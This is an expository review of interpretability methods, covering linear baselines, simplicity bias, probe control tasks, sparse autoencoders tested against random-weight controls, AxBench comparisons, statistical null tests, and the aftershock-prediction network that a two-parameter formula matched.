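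Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested this with a measure of how much of a network's success a linear model accounts for. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear model's prediction and Y the true label. The measure is

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

The first term is the information, in bits, that the network's prediction gives about the label. The second is the information this prediction adds for someone who already knows the linear model's prediction. If the network adds nothing, μ equals I(F; Y), and the linear model accounts for all of the network's success.

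The ratio of μ to I(F; Y) can be high even for unrelated models. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common and each filter has the same error rate on both, the ratio for the two 90% accurate filters is 0.60 when their errors are independent and 0.91 when they agree on 94% of emails. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared each linear model with a random classifier of the same accuracy.

The researchers used four yes-or-no tasks: handwritten digits 0–4 versus 5–9, animals versus objects in CIFAR-10, the first five CIFAR-10 classes versus the last five, and an artificial task with a wave-shaped boundary. The best linear models were about 87%, 75%, 58% and 80% accurate, respectively. Early in training, the linear model accounted for nearly all of the network's success. When the network's score reached the linear model's, that share was between 0.74 and 0.80, compared with 0.02 to 0.52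 for the random classifiers. This is good evidence that early learning is mostly linear on these tasks. The evidence is somewhat weaker for the first-five versus last-five task, because there they used a surrogate, a linear model fitted to the network's own predictions.

They also argue that the network retains the linear classifier for the rest of training, because μ levels off and doesn't fall as the network improves. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a network that gets everything right would have the same μ even if it had never gone through a linear phase. The measure can also be written as μ = I(L; Y) − I(L; Y | F). For a perfect network, the linear model's prediction adds no information about Y beyond the network's own, so the second term is zero and μ equals I(L; Y). A steady μ is more informative when the final network still makes many errors.

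A network that starts with a linear rule can end with a more complex one. The best linear model is 58% accurate on the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, but an 18-layer network reached more than 90%. Networks with two, four and six layers each accounted for its success only up to a certain point in training, which suggests that it learned increasingly complex rules. Nakkiran and colleagues also caution that early agreement with a linear model doesn't make the network itself linear. They trained a small network on points with a straight boundary between the classes and 10% of the labels wrong. Within a few hundred steps, the network's boundary was strongly curved wherever there were no training points, although a linear model still predicted its answers well on the data.

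### When the simple rule wins

Training tends to favour simple rules, and this simplicity bias can be extreme. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets with 50 features, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. On one feature, the two classes lay on either side of zero, so a linear rule could separate them. The other 49 features required a nonlinear rule because the classes alternated in several bands.

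Shah and colleagues tested which features trained networks used by replacing the values of some features with random values unrelated to the label. The networks did no better than guessing when the linear feature alone was randomized, while randomizing the other 49 made practically no difference. The networks also ignored photographs of cars and trucks when a handwritten 0 or 1 above each photograph revealed its class. In some artificial datasets, they relied on the simple feature even when noise had made it less predictive than the others.

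These networks do behave like a linear rule, and the evidence is much stronger than equal accuracy, since they would have scored perfectly whichever features they used. But the researchers had built the simple and complex features themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used such partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Researchers have also used several definitions of "simple" that are not equivalent, according to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026). These include functions that vary slowly and ReLU networks that use few of their possible linear pieces. A network may be simple in either of these ways without being close to a linear model of its inputs.

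The amount of training data also matters, as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + N × extra cost per example

N is the number of training examples, and rules that predict badly need more extra bits per example. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while a complex one takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1. The simple rule uses fewer bits in total up to 2,500 examples, after which the complex one uses fewer. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched between features in the order this theory predicts. More data could move them from colour, an unreliable shortcut, to the shape of the digit, but also from shape to a set of small watermarks, which predicted the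 label well in training but could fail elsewhere. A network that follows the linear rule on a small dataset may therefore stop following it on a larger one.

The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, can also change the outcome. Muon is a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that in simple models, gradient descent learns features one after another, starting with the strongest, while a simplified Muon learns them all at once. They also trained ordinary image networks on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position also revealed the digit. When the pixel indicated the wrong digit in test images, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) mostly predicted the handwritten digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly predicted the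 digit indicated by the pixel.

Both had learned from the same images. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage, since the pixel was now the stronger feature. Another optimizer, SAM, also seems to weaken simplicity bias. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proves that, in a model with one kind of attention layer, SAM learns features more evenly than gradient descent does early in training. Simplicity bias is a good reason to check whether a network follows a linear rule, but it doesn't by itself show that the network does.

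The bias toward simple rules may be particularly strong in transformers. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work on rules, such as XOR, that depend on only a few of many yes-or-no inputs. In that work, the bias was so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets on which transformers failed to learn.

### Models that separate on new data

Two models that agree on a test set may disagree when the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this with small transformers and simplified copies of them. Each copy is the original network with one part replaced by something easier to interpret, so it is not a linear model, and it had a better chance of matching the original than a separately trained baseline would.

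The main task was to close brackets correctly. In "([]{", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}", because the most recent open bracket has to close first. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network got every test case right when the pattern of opening and closing was familiar from training, almost every case when the pattern was new, and about 75% of cases when the nesting was deeper than in training.

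Friedman and colleagues simplified the network's second attention layer, which finds the bracket that needs closing. One method kept only the few directions along which the layer's internal vectors varied most. Another grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. With four directions kept, the simplified network gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar patterns, but often disagreed with it on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the network needed for unfamiliar patterns.

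A third simplification had the opposite effect. Attention normally spreads its weight over several earlier brackets, but this version put all of it on the highest-scoring one. The copy was faithful to the original on familiar and new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. This higher accuracy is also a failure of fidelity, although it is easy to mistake for a success. A researcher who studied only the copy would have overestimated how well the network handles deeper nesting.

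The gap also appeared when larger networks trained on Java code predicted the next character in other programming languages. It was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, which depend more on the immediate context. One attention head (a part of a layer) seems to copy earlier text, and simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one part at a time, so the gaps may be much larger or smaller in a large language model.

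Eshbaugh found a similar change with a linear surrogate. He trained a network to predict California house prices using only areas in the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score, which measures how closely the surrogate imitates the network, was about 0.65 in those areas, 0.29 in the poorest tenth and about 0.65 again in the richest tenth. The network was more accurate than the surrogate in the middle range, with a typical error of 0.52 compared with 0.72, but less accurate in the richest tenth, with 0.93 compared with 0.84. The score was about the same in both places, so it did not reflect this reversal in accuracy.

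### What would show that they do the same thing

To justify the claim that "the network is doing what the linear model does", researchers have to decide what "doing" means. If it means making the same predictions on one kind of data, they need both models' outputs for every test example. The linear model should agree with the network about as often as a retrained copy of the network does, and share about as many of its errors. Within each class, the two models should also give high and low scores to the same examples. Researchers also need to examine the remaining disagreements, because two models that agree on 94% of patients may disagree on nearly everyone with a particular rare disease.

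If the claim covers new inputs, the test data should include cases where linear and nonlinear accounts predict different answers. A linear model responds only to its weighted sum, so researchers can change an input without changing the sum and check that the network's output stays the same. They can then change the sum and check that the output moves by the right amount. Shah and colleagues' randomization is a version of this test. The altered inputs should remain realistic. The small network with the curved boundary would fail this test on points far from its training data, even though a linear model predicts its answers well on the data the network was meant for.

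Passing all these tests still would not show how the network computes its answers. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same sorted list by different steps. A claim about the steps requires evidence from inside the network, preferably from changing an internal signal and observing the effect on the output, as Hernandez and colleagues did with facts about musicians.

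Similar patterns inside two models are not enough to show that the models work the same way. Among the models whose internals Chlenski and colleagues could examine, average attention to each sentence was very similar, with a median r² of 0.90 between models. But one model's attention barely predicted which sentences changed another model's answer when the researchers removed them, with a median r² of 0.005.

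## Testing interpretability methods against simple and random baselines

Interpretability tools need their own tests, because linear baselines don't test them. One test compares a tool with a simpler one on the same task. The other is a random control, in which researchers run the tool where there is nothing learned to find and check whether the results differ. A tool can pass either test and fail the other. A method for locating concepts in a language model might outperform every competing method and still "locate" just as many concepts in a model with random weights. Another might find nothing in the random model, yet work no better than averaging a few activations.

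Existing random controls randomize the labels, the network or the interpretability tool itself. Each kind tests something different.

### Probes and control tasks

Suppose a linear probe trained on a language model's activations correctly identifies the part of speech of 95% of words. This shows that part of speech can be predicted from weighted sums of the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses this information. The information also may not come from training, since Wieting and Kiela's untrained encoders retained some information about word order.

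A more powerful probe is often more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the network has computed. Suppose the activations contain two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, that the network never combines. A linear probe for their XOR fails, which correctly suggests that the network has not computed it. A probe with two hidden units gets every case right, but only because it computes the XOR itself. Similarly, a large enough probe could recognize objects from raw pixels, but this would not show that the pixels already represent objects.

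Similarly, in a network that predicts legal moves in Othello, researchers could read the colour of the piece on each square with nonlinear probes but not with linear ones. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work well if they are trained to classify pieces as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. A piece's colour is again the XOR of two features, whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. The nonlinear probes probably computed the colour from features that the network represented in a simpler way.

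Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. These tags mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

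selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 70% on randomly assigned tags, its selectivity is the difference, 25 points. If a nonlinear probe scores 97% and 90%, its selectivity is only 7 points, and its higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that popular nonlinear probes were accurate but not very selective, while linear probes were more selective and almost as accurate. High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe succeeded by memorizing, but the network may still not use the information that the probe reads.

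The best-known precedent for randomizing the network comes from work on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels in an image that mattered most to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that the maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so those maps couldn't have been showing what the network had learned.

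### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe needs labels, so it can only look for concepts that a researcher has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't have this restriction, which is a large part of their appeal. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in its activations, and that only a few of these features are active at a time. An SAE tries to recover the directions by rewriting an activation vector x as a longer but mostly empty list z:

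z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, where f is a function such as the ReLU that sets many entries to zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, the columns of W_dec. The entries of z are the latents, and each has its own direction. In its standard form, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two.

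Suppose an SAE for two-dimensional activations has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) perfectly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. The coefficients add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the sparsity penalty is lower when the SAE uses the third direction, even if the network produced the activation by combining the first two. A good, sparse reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

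Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. In automated interpretability, a language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description of the latent. The score measures how well a language model can predict from that description where the latent is active. Sparse probing tests how well one or a few latents classify texts by a known concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others alone. For example, a good edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave French as its answer for the language people speak in Paris.

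### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of these models. One version had random values for all its weights, another kept only the trained word vectors, and a third was the model before training. As a further control, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the vector no longer identified the token.

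Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE. Descriptions for the trained and random networks had similar AUCs in many settings, while the control with inconsistent tokens stayed near chance. The random networks scored lower in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The automated interpretability scores also did not reflect large differences between SAEs. An SAE with very few latents reconstructed activations much less accurately, but its descriptions scored about as well.

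The random networks had learned nothing, but a random network still gives the same token similar activations each time, so an SAE can devote a latent to that token, and a language model can describe when the latent is active. In a network with random weights throughout, one latent responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its description was about nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which makes a coincidence in spelling sound like an abstract concept.

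Heap and colleagues could separate trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activate a latent. Their measure, entropy, is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Average entropy rose with depth in trained networks, while in random ones it was usually lower and did not show this rise. Entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control with inconsistent tokens also had high entropy. Only the trained networks had latents that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate descriptions.

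The experiment covers one model family and one text dataset, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs miss what networks learn. They cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Their own result counts against using an average interpretability score as evidence of learned features.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

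Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. In one version they froze the decoder, so that every latent kept a random direction. In another they froze the encoder's weights, so that a random pattern determined when each latent became active. In a third, the decoder's directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

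The best random versions scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these scores come from different random versions, and none of them matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table shows results for one type of SAE on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time.

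| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The score a trivial method would get matters here as much as it does for benchmarks. Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing, and measured from there, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement and the nearly frozen one 72%. The editing score averages two measures, whether the chosen fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first and passes the second, so it should also score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, which is only slightly better than making no edit.

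Only the nearly frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing, and it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is practically zero, so these latents almost certainly can't line up closely with the network's features. But they can still move a long way towards them. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, while two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

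Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, while a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start scored 0.56. They take this stability as evidence that the measures don't require meaningful directions. Another interpretation is that a small amount of learning improves the score substantially, because most of the gain over the frozen decoder remained under the tighter limit.

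The trained SAEs still did significantly better than the random versions in most comparisons: 21 of 30 on single-latent probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. The comparisons covered two types of SAE, three layers in two language models and five random versions. In a later layer of Gemma, a trained SAE scored 0.81 on probing, compared with 0.76 for the best random version. Some of the ties on editing are uninformative, because outside the middle layer of Gemma even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

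The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss. Among tens of thousands of random latents, some will separate reviews from news, or French from German, by luck. Choosing the best latent for each concept then makes the SAE appear to have isolated those concepts. Researchers need to compare a high probing score with the best score from an equal number of random latents, not just with chance.

### Recovering features that the researchers planted

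Korznikov and colleagues also built a test in which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE to recover the directions, giving each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, one of these three, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK allows exactly 20 active latents in every example, while BatchTopK enforces that limit only on average over many examples.

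In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The planted features were active independently of one another, which is probably not true of features in a real model. However, a separate benchmark with correlated features gave similar results, with TopK again clearly ahead.

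This test is better evidence about whether SAEs recover features than any of the ties with baselines, because it compares the SAE's output with the true features. It shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input reasonably well while recovering almost none of those features. It doesn't show which type of SAE to use on a language model, since the random versions of TopK were competitive with the trained version on real activations.

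### Competing with simpler tools

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs are better than simpler tools at detecting a concept in text and at steering a model to write about it. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models. The concepts are descriptions of SAE latents from a public database, which should suit SAEs. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contain it, and the test set also included texts that use related words in a different sense.

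One of the simplest competitors is the difference in means, which needs no training beyond two averages:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

To detect the concept, the method takes the dot product of an activation and w. To steer the model, it adds a multiple of w to the activations. Like the other trained methods, it used 144 labelled texts per concept.

For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which punishes any weak part. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. These are the averages over the four layers:

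| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |

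The SAE detected concepts poorly, with an AUC of 0.695, but much of the problem seems to be the descriptions of its latents. When the researchers instead used the same labelled texts to choose a latent, the AUC rose to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the public descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

A description can also score well on automated interpretability and still fail here, because automated interpretability measures whether the description predicts where a latent is active, while this test measures whether the latent detects what the description names. Suppose a latent responds only to the word "trainers" and its description is "people who teach others". The description helps predict where the latent is active, since text containing "trainers" is more likely than random text to be about teaching. But the latent misses texts about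 professors and coaches that don't contain that word.

The bag-of-words baseline, which ignores the language model's activations, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical patterns in text written by language models. The detection half of AxBench may therefore be partly shallow, and a score of 0.94 on it is weak evidence that a method has found anything deeper than vocabulary. This doesn't make the SAE's result any better, since it scored much lower than the bag of words when it relied on its descriptions.

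The methods rank differently on steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily produce it. Choosing SAE latents with labels didn't improve steering. Prompting won by a wide margin, but it has an obvious advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is the right baseline for someone who wants a model to mention baseball, but it isn't an alternative explanation of what happens inside the model.

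*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on a wider range of data. As described in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), the experiment compared two classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. One classifier used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text, and the other used an SAE's latents for the same activations. The SAE-based classifier did not outperform the activation-based one, including when examples were few, labels were noisy or one answer was much rarer than the other.

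This outcome would be unsurprising with unlimited examples, because the SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they can't contain any information that the activations lack. The failures with few or noisy examples are more interesting. A list of ready-made concepts could have helped there, because a classifier would only have to pick out the relevant one.

### Choosing better latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions of latents. They matched latents to concepts using the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. After discarding rare tags and latents with little direct influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best-matching pairs. They steered the model by fixing a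 latent at a high value while the model wrote, choosing the strength separately for each pair.

On several forums, the scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, far above what Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. Prompting still scored higher overall, but steering nearly matched it on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears. The approach also worked in a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop it. Scores fell only slightly without the filter for influence on the output, so latents chosen only because they respond to a topic often made the model write about it too. This is good evidence that at least some latents do more than correlate with a concept.

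The comparison with LoRA is less certain, because Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from AxBench and did not run LoRA on their own tags, which are simpler than AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags. More importantly, Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the pairs and kept the best ones, so they selected the concepts as well as the latents, whereas AxBench fixes a concept and selects the best latent for it. This may be why choosing latents with labels helped them but not Wu and colleagues. Their result shows that SAEs contain some very effective steering directions, but not that an SAE will have one for whatever concept a user needs. The method also requires labels, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

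### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that they come from testing SAEs for the wrong use. In AxBench and the 113 classification tasks, someone names a concept first and the tool has to act on it. They think SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, a researcher who hasn't thought of surprise as a reason people click on headlines wouldn't know to train a probe for it. This matters for research priorities because Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which advises starting with simple methods, has given SAE research a lower priority since the negative results.

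Their main example is a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues that searched for concepts in headlines that predict reader engagement. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, short word sequences, asking a language model, or the same procedure without an SAE. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

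In another example, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model writes rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model followed it with a line ending in "rabbit". Using a close relative of an SAE, the researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, a position where few people would have trained a probe for "rabbit". The model seemed to plan the rhyme in advance, which they confirmed by intervening on its activations.

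SAE latents can also be useful for discovery when they are too inaccurate for detection. A latent for protests that misses half of all protest headlines is a bad detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis about those headlines. Researchers can then test the hypothesis without the SAE by labeling the headlines directly.

This distinction is a strong reply to the competitions, but it doesn't address the random controls. Heap and colleagues showed that an SAE can produce plausible descriptions for a network that has learned nothing, and discovery begins with such descriptions. Peng and colleagues also concede that SAEs may become competitive on known concepts, so their distinction doesn't set a fixed limit on what SAEs can do. It is useful for working out what a better test would have to measure.

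### A fair baseline for discovery

A fair test of discovery would give every method the same texts, the same number of attempts and the same procedure for checking hypotheses on new data. The number of attempts matters because many candidates can appear by chance. If none of 73,728 latents had any connection with engagement, about 3,700 would still pass an uncorrected significance test at the 5% level. The comparison should therefore count the hypotheses that replicate on new data.

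Movva and colleagues compared the SAE with several sensible competitors. They could add an SAE with frozen random directions and select, describe and check its features in the same way. If it matched the trained SAE, the hypotheses about headlines would be just as useful, because they are claims about the world. The result would only show that training the decoder was unnecessary. But the claim that a model plans its rhymes is about the network, so testing it requires intervening on that network, whichever method led to the claim.

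As a second control, researchers could shuffle the engagement figures among the headlines. Any hypothesis that then passes the checks is a false alarm. They could also plant a concept, as Korznikov and colleagues planted directions. For example, they could raise the engagement figures for headlines that mention the weather and give the data to analysts who don't know what to look for. The share of planted concepts that each method recovers would measure discovery directly, though it would favour methods that are good at finding the kinds of concept researchers think of planting.

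### Testing findings against explicit alternatives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations shown. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate and compare it with explicit alternatives.

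The simplest version applies the same method to B randomized networks and records a score for each, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the trained one.

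The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an older language model, using 100 random copies of the model for comparison. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained model, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies in any layer. This fits the success of word averages on such tasks. The probes use the average activation over a text, and even a random network gives each word a fairly consistent activation, so the average retains much of the information that a bag of words would.

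For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better on the trained model than on copies with random weights. The other layers still contain the information, since a word's identity alone often reveals its part of speech. If a probe does better than guessing, it can read something from the activations. A paper that claims training made this information easier to read needs to show that the probe does better on the trained model than on the random copies.

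Random weights throughout are only one possible alternative, and the paper lists others that test narrower claims:

| Alternative | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Randomize all weights | The finding comes from the architecture and the text |
| Randomize one block | The finding doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Shuffle the labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit anything |
| Rotate the activations at random | The finding would look the same along any set of axes |
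| Use a partly trained network | The finding was already there earlier in training |

The right baseline depends on the claim. Randomly rotating the activations should leave a linear probe's accuracy practically unchanged, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match. A random rotation is therefore a useful baseline for testing whether a particular neuron represents a concept, but not for testing whether the concept is present at all.

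Beating random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a network has two separate pathways, each of which can produce the right answer alone. One researcher isolates the first and another isolates the second, and both explanations reproduce the network's answers far better than anything in a random network would. Both explanations pass, so the test can't distinguish them. The paper describes this problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability, as more serious than false alarms. Better interventions may separate the explanations, for example by transferring activations from one input to another instead of only switching parts off. When they don't, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

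The paper applies these requirements to findings and exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. Researchers can therefore use an SAE that has passed none of these tests to form the hypothesis that a model plans its rhymes. But anyone who reports the planning as a fact about the model has to say which alternative explanations the evidence rules out.

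## Should interpretability check simple sufficient explanations first?

Seismologists can forecast how quickly aftershocks die down much better than where they will occur. In 2018, researchers from Harvard and Google trained a deep network to predict where aftershocks would occur and then worked out what it had learned. Their explanation matched the network closely, but a formula with two fitted numbers predicted the locations as well as the network did. The dispute that followed is a good test of the view that interpretability research should begin by looking for a simple sufficient explanation, meaning the simplest account that reproduces the evidence offered for a claim.

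### A network and a two-parameter formula

Six numbers describe how an earthquake changes the stress at a point in the surrounding rock. The Coulomb criterion is the classical way to turn them into an aftershock forecast. It estimates whether the change pushed nearby faults closer to slipping or further from it. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a neural network to learn a rule instead. They divided the area around each of 199 earthquakes into cells, and the network predicted which cells would contain at least one aftershock. Its inputs for each cell were the absolute values of the six stress changes and the negatives of those absolute values. The network had six hidden layers and 13,451 weights and biases.

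The network had an AUC of 0.849 on earthquakes kept out of training, compared with 0.583 for the Coulomb criterion. The researchers then compared its output with known physical quantities and found three that each explained more than 98% of the variance in its predictions: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises criterion (which engineers use to predict when metal gives way) and the sum of the absolute stress changes.

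Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, took the last of these quantities, A, and fitted a logistic regression with this score:

z = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ A

A model with only two fitted parameters, β₀ and β₁, reached an AUC of 0.85. Mignan and Broccardo also pointed out that the network's team had published AUCs of about 0.85 for the same quantities in 2017. The Coulomb criterion, the baseline that the network beat, had achieved 24% of the network's improvement over chance, so it was a weak baseline, and the team already had a strong one.

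Their second formula uses no stress at all. It needs only the distance r from the cell to the ruptured part of the fault and the average slip d, both in metres:

z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

The formula's AUC was 0.86. Because 1.16 is half of 2.32, the score depends only on r/√d, where r is distance and d is slip, so four times the slip has the same effect as half the distance. For one metre of slip, the predicted probability of an aftershock is 0.71 at 10 km and 0.19 at 100 km. These probabilities are far too high for real forecasts, because the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks. In the test data, only 5.4% of the cells that the formula rated above 0.5 contained an aftershock, and the network did no better.

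In a longer review, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, Mignan and Broccardo explain why such a simple model was enough. Taking absolute values discards where stress rose and where it fell, which the Coulomb criterion relies on. What remains depends mostly on distance and slip. The six inputs with minus signs added nothing, since a weight on −|x| has the same effect as the opposite weight on |x|. A network with a single hidden layer of 30 units also had an AUC of 0.85.

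### What the original team replied

*Nature* published the criticism in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, with a reply by Brendan Meade, the original team's senior member. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), Meade answered that a simpler model's ability to approximate the network was "a core result of our paper".

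He was right about that. The 2018 paper reports the three quantities in its abstract, and the explanation described the network's output very accurately. The tie also makes the network modestly useful as a check on A. The network was flexible enough to learn many other patterns in the inputs, but it predicted aftershocks no better than A, so A probably misses little of the information in those inputs that helps to predict them.

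But the abstract also presents the result as a machine-learning-driven insight into quantities that may control how earthquakes trigger one another. The network added no support for this, since the quantities had scored as well before anyone trained it. Distance and slip also scored as well, without any measure of stress. So an explanation can be faithful to a network even when the network adds nothing to the conclusion people draw from the explanation.

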